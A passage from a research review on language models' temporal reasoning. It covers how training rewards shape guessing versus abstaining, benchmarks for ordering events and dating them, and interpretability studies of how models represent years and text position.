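Scores that count declining to answer as a failure can also encourage guessing, because a developer who chose between models on those scores alone would favour the ones that guess. Without documents, Claude often declined to answer TIDE's questions and averaged 25.9%, compared with 35.4% for GPT-5.2, the best model in that test. With the documents supplied, Claude came second of the nine models. When Wallat and colleagues asked models to label claims as true, false or contradictory, GPT-4 got 36.5% right and the weaker Jamba 1.5 got 52.5%. They suggest this is partly because better-calibrated models more often decline for lack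 of information.

Training can build in the same preference. Liu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Time-R1*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to date news events from a headline and a short summary. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The prompt includes the instruction "Always provide your best inferred date, even if the information is ambiguous." The answer must be a year and a month, and its accuracy score is

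accuracy score = e^(−0.1 × months off)

| Error | Accuracy score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| 1 month | 0.90 |
| 3 months | 0.74 |
| 1 year | 0.30 |
| 10 years | 0.00 |

For part of the training, harder articles were scored with a more lenient formula, which still gave 0.43 to a date that was off by a year. Giving credit for near misses is sensible, and Date F1 gives none, but the training score also gives high scores to uninformed guesses. If an event was equally likely to have happened in any month of 2026, a model that always answered "June" would average 0.75 while being right one time in twelve.

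Refusing always scores lower than guessing. An answer such as "none" gets nothing for accuracy and a penalty of 0.1 to 0.3, depending on the stage of training. A guess that is ten years off still gets 0.1 for correct formatting.

The generous credit for near misses also makes the results hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues tested their trained model, Time-R1, on news from August 2024 to February 2025, after the original model's training data ended. It averaged 0.778 out of a possible 1.1, higher than DeepSeek-R1, which is more than 200 times larger. But a program that answered "November 2024" to every question would never be more than three months off, so it would score at least 0.84 on every article. Choosing that answer would require knowing which months the test covered, but Time-R1's training had included articles that another model made up for exactly those months.

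Models also earn credit for dating events by when they were reported, because Liu and colleagues count the article's publication month as the correct answer. One of their examples is an article about conservative commentators gloating after President Biden's debate performance. The model answered June 2024, which was correct for the debate on 27 June, but it lost credit because the article appeared in July.

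### What happens when "No Answer" earns a reward?

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, tried to teach small models when to abstain. They used TimeQA, a set of questions about what was true at a particular time, each paired with a long passage of text. Some questions have no answer. For example, the actress Anna Karina had no husband from 1966 to 1967, but GPT-4o, when asked who her spouse was in those years, named Pierre Fabre, whom she married later.

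Their reward has three cases:

- A correct "No Answer" earns 1.
- A correct answer earns up to 2, made up of 1 for an exact match and up to 1 for shared wording.
- Answering an unanswerable question earns 0, and so does abstaining on an answerable one.

A correctly formatted response earns another 0.5 in every case, so this doesn't affect the choice between guessing and abstaining.

Suppose a question has a 50% chance of being unanswerable, and the model would be right 60% of the time if it is answerable. The expected rewards are

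guessing: 0.5 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.6

abstaining: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

To maximize its expected score, the model should guess, even though 70% of its guesses would be wrong. Subtracting 0.2 for each wrong answer would lower the expected score for guessing from 0.6 to 0.6 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.46, which is less than the model would get by not guessing.

More generally, let u be the chance that the question is unanswerable and p the chance of a correct answer if it is answerable. Guessing pays when

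p > u / (2 × (1 − u))

This helps to explain when the trained model abstained. In the easier half of TimeQA, 12.4% of the questions are unanswerable. A model that can't tell which ones should guess whenever p is above about 7%, and the trained model rarely abstained. When Zhou and colleagues raised the unanswerable share to 50%, the model abstained on every question. At that share, guessing is the better choice only if p is above 50%, which a model this small may well not reach.

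If a model could recognize unanswerable questions, u would be close to 0 or 1 for each question, and the model would do well under either mixture. The same reward would then train it to answer some questions and abstain on others. The swing from one extreme to the other suggests that the model had learned how often to abstain but not which questions to abstain on.

Zhou and colleagues compared two kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce correct answers. For reinforcement learning, they first fine-tuned the model on worked reasoning from a stronger model and then applied the reward. These are the percentages of answers that exactly matched the reference when the models had the passage to read:

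| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untrained | 8.1% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, supervised fine-tuning | 1.8% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, reinforcement learning | 43.4% | 35.8% |
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| o4-mini | 44.1% | 37.1% |

The exact-match score understates how well the fine-tuned model did, since its answers shared far more words with the reference answers than the untrained model's did. After reinforcement learning, a very small model outperformed GPT-4o but not o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025.

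The effects on abstention were less encouraging. After supervised fine-tuning, the model answered more of the answerable questions, but also more of the unanswerable ones. Reinforcement learning increased correct abstentions on the easier questions, but on the harder ones it led the model to answer many more questions that had no answer. This is a problem for chronologies, because a model most needs to leave a date open when the date is hardest to determine.

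The training also damaged the model's ability to abstain on other subjects. Zhou and colleagues tested it on a version of SQuAD v2, a general reading test, that had 1,531 unanswerable questions. Before training, the small model correctly abstained on 1,266 of them, but it also abstained on 1,047 questions that did have answers. After reinforcement learning on the easier TimeQA questions, it abstained on only 11 unanswerable questions and 4 answerable ones. In a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, supervised fine-tuning raised correct abstentions from 193 to 1,062.

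Changing the prompt mostly led to the same trade-off between abstaining too often and too rarely. When Zhou and colleagues added examples of what not to do, the model abstained more often, both when it should have and when it shouldn't have. When they gave it more facts extracted from the passage, it abstained less often. If the same happens with news articles, adding more reports about the fire could make a model more likely to date the valve replacement, even if none of the new reports mentioned a valve.

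Few TimeQA questions have a date as the answer, and the models that Zhou and colleagues trained are tiny by current standards. A stronger model should be better at recognizing when the evidence is insufficient. But the reward works the same way for a model of any size, and the more often a model's guesses are right, the more reward it can expect from guessing.

### The case for a best guess with a range

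Answering only "unknown" can be as misleading as inventing a date. For the valve failure, that answer would leave out the month and the conclusion that the valve failed before the fire. Unlike an answer about who was married to whom, a date can be approximately right, and an interval can show how approximate it is.

Neither of the two training rewards has a place for an interval. Liu and colleagues give credit for being close but require a single month. Zhou and colleagues allow "No Answer" but nothing between that and a full answer. Statisticians have a standard way to score ranges, called the interval score, which could fill the gap. For a range that should contain the true date 90% of the time, the score is

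score = width in days + 20 × (days by which the range misses the true date)

Lower scores are better. Suppose it later turns out that the company replaced the valve on 20 February 2026.

| Answer | Width | Missed by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 April 2026 | 0 days | 45 days | 900 |
| Some time in 2026 | 364 days | 0 days | 364 |
| 1 February to 30 April 2026 | 88 days | 0 days | 88 |
| 20 February 2026 | 0 days | 0 days | 0 |

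An exact date still scores best if the model has good grounds for it. A confident wrong date scores far worse than a cautious range, and a uselessly wide range scores worse than a narrower one that contains the answer. The score therefore rewards a model for estimating its own uncertainty, which a reward for a single date does not.

There are good objections to printing guesses in a chronology at all. A model can invent a range as easily as a date. Readers may copy the guess without the range, and they will have to if their database has only one date field. A court may want only what the documents establish, which would exclude an estimate based on how quickly companies usually replace valves.

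Most of these objections disappear if the chronology keeps the estimate separate from the evidence. The date field for the valve replacement would hold "after the inspection; between January and 1 May 2026 if the memo concerns the same valve". A second, optional field could hold "probably February to April, assuming that the company acted soon after the inspection". A reader could use the estimate to decide which maintenance records to request, but ignore it in judging whether the valve was still faulty when the factory burned.

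To test whether a model invents its date ranges, researchers can ask it for 90% ranges on several hundred events whose dates they know but the documents don't give, then count how many ranges contain the true date. If only half do, the ranges are much too narrow, and the model's users should widen them or leave them out.

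## Can models put events in the right order?

A model can date every event correctly and still list the events in the wrong order. Models that answer without reasoning first often make this mistake with lists of ten or twenty well-known events, while a model that reasons first can sort a familiar list perfectly. Stories with few dates are harder because the model has to work out the order from less direct clues.

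### Sorting events with known dates

People who test financial forecasts on past data sometimes tell a model to use only information from before 2016. This works only if the model can tell which events came earlier. In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025) tested this ability. They collected over 1,000 twentieth-century events from Wikipedia and asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, for the year of each. They then had the model sort random selections from 100 events it had dated correctly, one for each year of the century, so wrongly remembered years can't explain its mistakes.

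| Events in the list | Lists in perfect order | Kendall's tau | Pairs of events | Pairs reversed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 45% | 0.88 | 10 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.88 | 45 | 3 |
| 20 | 0% | 0.87 | 190 | 12 |
| 50 | 0% | 0.81 | 1,225 | 116 |
| 100 | 0% | 0.66 | 4,950 | 840 |

The share of lists in perfect order is the exact-match rate. A list with two neighbours swapped fails this test just as a random list does. Kendall's tau gives partial credit by comparing every pair of events:

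tau = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

On Kendall's tau, a perfectly ordered list scores 1, an exactly reversed list scores −1, and random lists average 0. A tau of 0.87 means that (1 − 0.87) / 2, or 6.5%, of the pairs are reversed. In a list of 20 events, which has 190 pairs, that is about 12 pairs.

GPT-4.1 ordered about 94% of the pairs correctly whether the list had five events or twenty. But a list of twenty has 19 times as many pairs as a list of five, so the same error rate almost guarantees at least one mistake in the longer list. The model's accuracy on individual pairs fell only on the longest lists, to 83% for 100 events.

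A chronology can have a high tau and still get an important pair of events in the wrong order, because tau gives every pair the same weight. A lawyer reading a chronology of the factory fire may care only about whether the warning came before the fire.

Spreading the events over 2,000 years hardly helped. GPT-4.1 sorted 55% of these lists perfectly with five events, 20% with ten and none with fifteen. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman conclude that wider gaps make sorting easier, but they ran only 20 lists of each length, so the difference between 45% and 55% is two lists. A person could easily sort both versions by writing the year beside each event. GPT-4.1 couldn't write out the years because the prompt told it to return only the sorted list.

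### Reasoning before answering

Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman next gave several models shuffled lists of 2 to 43 American presidents. They left out Grover Cleveland and Donald Trump, whose terms were not consecutive. One model was OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, which has a reasoning effort setting that controls its reasoning budget.

| GPT-5's reasoning effort | 5 names | 10 names | 20 names | 43 names |
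|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 95% | 40% | 15% | 0% |
| Low | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Medium | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| High | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5 sorted all 200 lists perfectly at both medium and high reasoning effort. At low effort, it got one list of 25 names wrong. The model presumably had the same facts available at every setting, so the difference came from how much it reasoned.

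GPT-5's reasoning is hidden, but a published excerpt from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, shows one use of the extra text. Claude wrote out the presidents with their years in office, marked some as "not on the list", and then copied the others in order. It is unclear how well this worked. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman write that Claude sorted every list perfectly with extended reasoning, but their detailed results show it falling to 55% on 43 names.

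Presidents are unusually easy to order because a model can recite the whole sequence from memory and leave out the names it doesn't need. GPT-4.1 seems to have recited the sequence without leaving any out. When it received all 43 names, its tau was 1.00, but it never matched the correct list, and in 19 of 20 trials it returned extra names. These were presumably Cleveland and Trump, the only presidents missing from the prompt.

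Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman did not test GPT-5 on the twentieth-century events, for which no such memorized list exists. Still, a model that knows the year of each event should be able to write the years down and sort them. Models have also become much stronger since GPT-5, so sorting known dates is probably no longer a serious problem for a model with a reasoning budget.

Reasoning also helped models choose which names to sort. When the prompt asked for only the presidents born in Ohio or Virginia, GPT-4.1 never picked the right 15 names in 100 attempts and wrongly included James Buchanan and Millard Fillmore every time. Claude 3.7 picked the right names twice without extended reasoning and 98 times with it. GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort picked them every time. Choosing which events to include was the largest source of error in the timelines that *TimelineAgent* built from news articles.

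### Replacing some of the dates

In a biography, "in 1998" may appear next to "eight years later". Sun, Tong and colleagues, in *Time Tells* (2025), measured how much this mixture matters by asking models and three people to sort sentences from short biographies. In 30 passages they left the original dates alone. In another 70 they rewrote some dates as intervals or as references to other events. These are the shares of passages in perfect order:

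| | Original dates | Some dates rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 63% | 60% |
| QwQ-32B | 63% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 42% |
| Three people | 56% each | 30%, 34% and 42% |

The rewriting barely affected the two reasoning models, but GPT-4 and all three people did considerably worse. The comparison is rough because the two columns come from different passages and a single passage is worth three points in the first column. Some passages may also have no single correct order. In one published example, two sentences date the design of East Germany's traffic-light figures to 1961, and nothing shows which should come first.

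In a follow-up test, Sun and colleagues hid one year in each set of four sentences. The exact-match rate of all three models they tested fell to between 0% and 3%, and tau fell to about zero. They conclude that the models depend heavily on explicit dates, but a fault in the test seems a more likely explanation for scores this low. A model that sorted the other three sentences correctly and placed the fourth at random would get a quarter of the sets right, with an average tau above 0.5. For tau to fall to zero, hiding one year would also have to scramble the order of the other three sentences, which is hard to believe.

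### Stories told almost entirely in relative time

Sakhawat and colleagues set a harder task with 360 short narratives that contain few dates. The typical story has 241 words and 17 events. The model had to return a table with a row and a column for every event, giving one of Allen's thirteen relations between each event and every other, or 272 relations for 17 events. Each pair appears twice, once in each direction, so the table also shows whether the model contradicts itself.

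They ran the test in October 2026 on five inexpensive models, and the 1,800 answers cost $8.84 in total. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the strongest models of the time would have performed.

About 61% of the scored pairs have the relation "before", so a program that always answers "before" would be right that often. The main score is therefore macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the thirteen relations, which gives a rare relation such as "overlaps" as much weight as "before".

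| Model | Usable answers | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, usable answers | Macro-F1, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 60.0% | 45.2% | 75.3% | 0.270 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 48.1% | 35.0% | 72.8% | 0.215 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 57.7% | 32.8% | 56.9% | 0.128 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 34.5% | 20.2% | 58.5% | 0.119 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 2.4% | 0.1% | 4.9% | 0.003 |
| Always "before" | 100% | 60.7% | 60.7% | 0.058 |

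No model matched the accuracy of always answering "before", mainly because so many answers were unusable. The program that read the tables discarded any row with the wrong number of symbols, because there was no way to match the symbols to events. More than three quarters of DeepSeek's faulty rows had just one symbol too many or too few. The share of unusable answers rose with the number of events. GPT-6-Luna gave usable answers for at least 97% of pairs in stories with at most 15 events, but for only 10% in stories with more than 40.

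Sakhawat and colleagues later wrote a more forgiving program. It lines up a faulty row from the left end, then from the right end, and keeps the symbols on which both readings agree. Suppose the row for the first of six events contains seven symbols:

– before before before before meets before

The dash stands for the event itself. Both readings give "before" for the second, third and fourth events, so the program keeps those answers. They differ on the fifth and sixth, so it leaves them blank. It then fills some of the blanks from the same pair's entry in the other half of the table.

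This recovered enough answers to raise DeepSeek's accuracy from 45% to about 63%, which is within the margin of error of the score from always answering "before". GPT-6-Luna rose from 35% to 58%. Most of the shortfall in accuracy therefore came from badly formed tables. But DeepSeek's macro-F1 rose only from 0.270 to 0.301, because the models still did badly on the rarer relations.

The models' mistakes seem to come more from misreading the story than from faulty logic. For each error on a pair of events at least two sentences apart, Sakhawat and colleagues checked whether the right answer followed from two relations the model had already given correctly. It did for only 4.4% of DeepSeek's errors and an even smaller share of the other models' errors. For pairs that a model got right, two such relations were available 66% to 78% of the time. Errors therefore cluster, so a model that misplaces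 the factory inspection is likely to get its relations to the valve failure, the warning and the fire all wrong.

Calendar expressions, such as weekdays and month names, didn't make the task easier. DeepSeek was right on 72% of the answered pairs when both events had such an expression in their sentence, and on 75% when neither did. Most of the expressions were phrases like "on Tuesday" or "that Friday", which don't establish an order until the reader knows which week each belongs to.

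Some of the answers counted as model errors may be annotation errors. Each story has a single annotation, and nobody has measured how well people do on the whole set. On 665 pairs, at least four of the five models gave the same answer, which differed from the annotation, most often "before" where the annotator had written "meets".

### Events that overlap

The models almost never identified partial overlaps. No model's F1 exceeded 0.07 for "overlaps" or its converse, while DeepSeek reached 0.65 for "before" and about 0.4 for "during" and "contains". Partial overlaps make up only 2.5% of the pairs, so the exact scores are uncertain, but they were low for every model.

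When DeepSeek misread an overlap, it usually got three of the four endpoint comparisons right. One such mistake is labeling an overlap "before", which correctly identifies the event that started first but wrongly puts its end before the other event's start. Storytellers rarely mention when an event ended, so readers have to judge from experience how long it probably lasted.

Suppose engineers were still replacing the factory's valve when the fire broke out. A chronology that lists the replacement before the fire has the starting times in the right order, but it implies that the new valve was working when the fire began. It also hides the possibility that the replacement work caused the fire.

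Overlaps can be difficult even when a model knows the dates. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman asked GPT-4.1 whether groups of presidents had all been alive at the same time, which is true if the last one born was born before the first one died. In batches where the right answer was always yes, GPT-4.1 got 87% to 91% of the pairs right, but only 62% to 66% of the groups of four. It had no reasoning budget for this test either, and a budget would have let it compare the birth and death years before answering.

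### Flashbacks and the order of telling

One of the 360 stories describes a job interview and mentions only later that the application "had actually been shortlisted in July". Readers normally assume that events happened in the order the writer tells them, but this flashback requires them to place the shortlisting before the interview.

Every model was less accurate when the story told the later event first, excluding Mistral-Nemo, which produced almost nothing usable. DeepSeek got 54% of pairs right when the story followed the order of events and 42% when it reversed them. Gemini's accuracy fell from 45% to 21%. When DeepSeek, GPT-6-Luna or Gemini gave a wrong answer about a reversed pair, it followed the story's order about three quarters of the time.

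These figures alone don't prove that the order of telling caused the errors, because reversed pairs might also be harder in other ways. Sakhawat and colleagues ran a regression that controlled for the number of sentences between the events and for the correct relation, and found no significant effect of the order of telling for any of the four models.

They explain that the regression could not have detected the effect. The prompt listed the story's events, and the scoring compared each pair in list order, so "after" was the correct answer exactly when the list put the later event first. Controlling for the correct relation therefore also removed the influence of list order, which matched the order of telling for 93% of pairs.

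Separating the list from the story gives a clearer picture. These are DeepSeek's results on the before-and-after pairs it answered:

| Order of the list and the story | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both follow the order of events | 90.9% |
| Only one of them reverses it | 92.3% and 91.6% |
| Both reverse it | 73.9% |

DeepSeek had trouble only when the story was a flashback and the list was in reverse chronological order. It did well with either one alone. GPT-6-Luna showed a similar pattern, with accuracy falling to 71% when both were reversed. A new regression confirmed that combining the two had an effect for DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen, but the effect for GPT-6-Luna was not significant. Gemini seemed to rely mostly on the order of the list. Its accuracy fell to 38% or lower when the list was reversed, whatever the order of the story.

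The factory case has both problems, because the reports cover the fire first, then the warning, then the valve failure, and a program that extracts events as it reads will list them in the same order. The list is easier to fix than the story, since a system's designer can choose a different list order. Part of the measured difficulty with flashbacks also comes from how the researchers arranged their lists. Shuffling the lists would have better separated the effects of story order and list order, since only about 8% of the pairs in DeepSeek's results had one of these reversed without the other.

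### Why a consistent timeline can still be wrong

Dating the fire, the warning and the valve failure by when they were reported reverses their order, but the resulting timeline contains no contradiction. Any numbered list of distinct events is consistent, because no event in it can come before itself. Contradictions can appear only when a model states the relations separately, for example by saying that the failure came before the warning, the warning before the fire, and the fire before the failure.

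In tests by Sakhawat and colleagues, DeepSeek's two answers about the same pair of events conflicted only 0.3% of the time, compared with 37.6% for Qwen. But a quarter of DeepSeek's usable answers were wrong.

The researchers also tried to improve the answers by making them consistent. For each story, a program searched for a complete set of relations that contained no contradiction and kept as many of the model's answers as it could. As a comparison, they left all the answers alone and wrote "before" in every blank. The accuracy over all pairs was:

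| Model | Original answers | Made consistent | Blanks filled with "before" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45.2% | 59.1% | 70.2% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 32.8% | 41.7% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 20.2% | 29.5% | 59.4% |

Nearly all of the repair's gain came from filling blanks, and filling them without any logic worked better. On pairs the models had already answered, the repair changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points for DeepSeek and by at most 2.5 points for any model. When the program overruled a model, it turned a wrong answer into a right one 22% to 55% of the time, depending on the model.

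The program does so poorly because a contradiction shows that something is wrong but not what. In the loop of failure, warning and fire, any of the three statements could be the false one. The program keeps as many answers as it can, which doesn't help if most of the answers about an event are wrong.

In *Can LLMs Help Encoder Models Maintain Both High Accuracy and Consistency*, Meir and Bar (2025) compared language models with an encoder, a smaller model that they trained on labelled examples to classify one pair of events at a time. On 20 news documents, the encoder scored an F1 of 80.3, but its answers contained loops in nine documents, with an average of 77 loops in each. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, produced no loops when asked for all of a document's relations at once, but their F1 was between 3 and 16.

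A model that outputs few relations has few chances to contradict itself, so the lack of loops doesn't show that these models had a better grasp of the story. GPT-4o-mini, for example, had an F1 of 58.4 both when it labelled only the pairs that human annotators had labelled and when it labelled many more pairs from nearby sentences, but the number of documents with loops rose from 6 to 18. The prompt may also have contributed to the very low scores for whole documents, because it told the models to leave out relations that followed from others.

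Removing the loops from the encoder's output made it less accurate. Meir and Bar deleted one relation from each loop until no loops remained. When they deleted the relation with the encoder's lowest confidence score, F1 fell from 80.3 to 74.7. When they used GPT-4o to choose the relation, F1 fell to 67.0. Many of the deleted relations must have been correct. A loop is a good reason to reread the documents, but breaking it automatically can discard a correct relation and keep a false one.

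### Putting shuffled news in order

*Sequencing News Articles with Large Language Models within Enterprise Risk Management Context* (Debeljak, Mladenić and Kenda, 2025) tested 20 models on sorting three sets of ten business news articles, each shuffled and stripped of explicit dates. The articles came out between March and early May 2025 and covered American tariffs on the European Union, the price of gold, and the war in Ukraine. The correct answer appears to have been the order of publication, so the test concerns when the articles were published more than when the events happened.

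| Articles about | Average tau | Best model's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Gold | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Ukraine | 0.02 | 0.38 |

xAI's Grok 4 did best across the three sets, with an average tau of 0.75, followed by GPT-5 at 0.73. Ten articles make 45 pairs, so a tau of 0.75 means that five or six pairs are in the wrong order. On the Ukraine articles, the average model did no better than chance, the best model reversed 14 pairs, and none of the 20 models identified either the first or the last article.

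Some of these orders may be impossible to recover. Debeljak and colleagues acknowledge that an article can lack the information needed to place it, and that a model's explanation could sometimes support a different order equally well. The models still had to fill ten numbered positions, so they had to guess where to put any article they couldn't place. Debeljak and colleagues consider the best models good enough for practical work in risk management. The results for the tariff and gold articles support that view, but the results for the Ukraine articles count against it, and three sets of articles, each shuffled only once, are weak evidence.

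Telling the models which articles came first and last raised the average tau on Ukraine from 0.02 to 0.67. Part of that gain is automatic, because the two fixed articles settle 17 of the 45 pairs. With the other eight in random order, tau would still be about 0.38 on average. To reach 0.67, the models must have sorted those eight with a tau of roughly 0.47. The hints therefore also helped the models order the other eight articles, perhaps by showing in which direction the story ran.

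### Choosing the usual order

Models also know how things normally happen, and they can rely on that instead of the evidence. Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *What Happens When*, tested this with instructional videos of three to six steps. They gave the model a video and a shuffled list of captions, and asked it to put the captions in the order shown. Then they rearranged the steps in the video and asked again.

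One video shows someone laying stones in a circle around pine needles, lighting the needles, and looking at the ashes. GPT-4o correctly sorted the captions for these three steps. When the researchers swapped the first and last steps, so that the ashes came first, the model gave the same answer.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, all from 2024, sorted between 25% and 41% of the original videos perfectly but only about 2% to 3% of the rearranged ones. When a model sorted a video correctly at first but not after the change, it repeated its original answer 78% to 93% of the time. The 78% to 93% range excludes most of the videos, because the models had misordered them even before the change.

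GPT-4o and Gemini did much better when the events had no usual order. Ahn and colleagues joined unrelated clips, such as people swimming and eating spaghetti, and asked which actions appeared and in what order. With four clips, GPT-4o got 80% of the videos exactly right, Gemini 78% and people 85%. With eight clips, GPT-4o fell to 52% and Gemini to 59%, while people still got 80%. The researchers had chosen actions that models recognize easily, so the clips were simpler in some ways than the instructional videos. Even so, GPT-4o could evidently follow the order of events in a short video, and its failures on the rearranged videos came largely from expecting the usual sequence.

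A similar test with text could put the regulator's warning after the fire and check whether the model still places it before the fire. It would be harder to notice a model choosing the usual sequence when the documents leave the order open. The four factory documents don't show whether the inspection came before or after the fire. Inspectors often visit after a fire, so a model may well put the inspection second and the valve replacement third. That order could be right, but the model would be relying on what usually happens at factories, because none of the four documents supports it.

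## How is time represented inside a language model?

Researchers can look for the causes of wrong dates and orders inside open models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect and change. They have studied several different things under the name of time:

- the position of a passage in the context, meaning the text the model has been given (report A comes before report C)
- the date of an event (the fire broke out on 10 March 2026)
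- the period in which a fact holds (the factory had a faulty valve from January until somebody replaced it)

A model could handle one of these well and another badly. In the factory case they conflict, because the reports come in the reverse order of the events.

### Probes, attention heads and interventions

A language model splits text into tokens and represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, has 32 layers with 32 heads each.

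A probe is a formula that researchers fit to predict something, such as a year, from the activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If a probe works on examples it wasn't fitted to, the activations contain information about the year. In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark found that a linear probe could recover the year in which a person or thing existed, and they concluded that language models can learn a model of the world. *Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) objects that a "world model" is an agent's ability to simulate physical dynamics internally, which recovering a year from activations doesn't establish.

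A probe also can't show that the model uses the year when it answers a question. In *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) looked for a link by comparing models. In English, the models whose activations gave the clearest linear reading of dates tended to answer more questions about time correctly (a correlation of 0.77), but in Hausa the correlation was only 0.10. Even the English result could mean that more capable models do better on both measures.

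Researchers can test directly whether a model uses the information it encodes through a causal intervention, in which they change or block something inside the model and check whether its answer changes. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) did this with unfinished sentences such as "In 1960, there", which a model would normally continue with "was". In OLMo2-7B, they found a single weighted combination of activations that tracked whether the year was past or future. When they replaced its value with the value from a sentence about a different year, the verb changed to suit that year. The same search failed in a model with random weights, so the search method alone did not produce the result. OLMo2-7B therefore uses this information to choose a tense, although it may not use it to date events.

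Interventions need controls, because damaging any part of a model can spoil an answer. Interventions also show only that a component matters for the prompts tested.

### Which passage came first?

*Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (Pink, Vo and colleagues, July 2026) examined position in the context. The researchers recruited 97 people who had finished Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* in the previous 30 days, showed each of them about ten pairs of 50-word passages, and asked which passage in each pair came first in the book. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B answered the same kind of question with the whole novel in the prompt, its dates and chapter numbers removed.

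Both people and models did little better than chance on passages that were close together, and improved as the distance grew. The models got at least 70% right when the passages were far apart. The smaller model's accuracy did not differ significantly from people's at any distance, and the larger model did better than people on passages 16,000 to 24,000 words apart. But the people were remembering a book they had read days or weeks earlier, while the models had the full text available, where a simple text search would have found the right answer every time.

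Pink and colleagues then shuffled the novel in blocks of four sentences, which destroyed the plot, and asked the models about the order of passages in the shuffled version. Accuracy hardly changed, so the models can't have been relying on the plot or on having memorized the novel during training.

To find what the models did rely on, the researchers gave them 60,000 random nouns and searched each attention head for a signal that changed steadily from the beginning of the text to the end. They then checked whether the same signal put passages from other texts, including a House of Commons transcript, in order. One head in each model stood out. When a passage appears again in the question, this head draws information from the passage's first appearance, including the signal for its position. Pink and colleagues call this temporal context reinstatement.

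Removing the position signal from that head while the model processed the question lowered accuracy by 10–15%, to near chance. Repeating the test on every head in the smaller model showed that the task depended only on this one. Strengthening the signal by a factor of 1.75 raised accuracy by up to 9%. Many other heads contained information about position, so probing alone would have identified many candidates.

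The head seems to matter less in short texts. In a preliminary test, the smaller model had to order four passages from another novel. With a 25,000-word excerpt, removing the head lowered Kendall's tau from 0.31 to 0.11. With a 500-word excerpt, tau fell only from 0.63 to 0.54, so the model must have had other ways to find the order.

Qiu and colleagues found that the order of sentences in ordinary text correlates only weakly with the order of the events they describe, so position in the text is a poor guide to when events happened.

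### How a year changes the fact a model recalls

Cristiano Ronaldo played for Real Madrid in 2010 and for Juventus in 2020, so a model has to use the year to choose between the clubs. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, November 2026) examines how four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters use the year. The prompts had the form "In 2020, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", with years from 2010 to 2020.

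They first blocked tokens from drawing information from the year, in nine neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking the tokens of the name in the early to middle layers made the correct answer less likely. Blocking the last word, "for", had an effect from the middle layers onward. Blocking the verb "played" had little effect. The year therefore influences the answer by two routes, one through the name and one directly to the last word.

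To test the route through the name, Niwa and colleagues copied the activations at the end of the name from a prompt about one year into the same prompt about another. Copying from 2020 into 2010, for example, would make Juventus more likely and Real Madrid less likely, but would barely change the probabilities of the other clubs Ronaldo played for. Most of the change was specific to the subject of the sentence. When the researchers added the average difference between the two years for other people and things, which would capture a general signal for "2020", they got at most about a quarter of the effect.

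On the direct route, the last word receives the year but not yet a preference for any club. When the researchers transferred only this signal from one prompt to the other, the preference moved 37% to 49% of the way towards the other year's answer. When they also froze the MLPs at the last word, the preference moved by 1% or less. The upper-layer MLPs at the last word therefore convert the year into a preference for a club.

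The effects of the two routes are roughly additive and together account for 69% to 90% of the year's influence. The route through the name contributed 64% to 75% of the combined effect for political offices, but only 20% to 46% for sports teams.

The study doesn't show when or why this process fails, because Niwa and colleagues analysed only questions that the models answered correctly. They also put the year first in every prompt. A token can use information only from earlier tokens, so in "Which club did Ronaldo play for in 2020?" the name can't pick up the year. The direct route might compensate, but they didn't test this.

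Their prompts also give the year and have the model supply the fact, whereas building a chronology usually requires working out the year from the fact. Wallat and colleagues found that models often fail at this even when they can answer the original question.

In an earlier study, *Does Time Have Its Place?* (2025), Park, Yoon and colleagues looked for attention heads that matter for facts that change over time but not for other facts. They called these "temporal heads" and switched them off in three small models from 2023 and 2024. The table shows the average probability of the correct answer.

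| Model | Heads switched off | Changing facts, before and after | Unchanging facts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 29.7% → 25.6% | 61.8% → 61.7% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 1 | 22.4% → 19.8% | 62.7% → 62.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 1 | 35.4% → 26.0% | 59.8% → 60.6% |

The heads clearly help the models recall facts for a given year and do little for facts that stay the same. But the models kept 73% to 88% of their original scores on changing facts, so these heads can't be the only place where the year has an effect.

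### Telling a model what year it is

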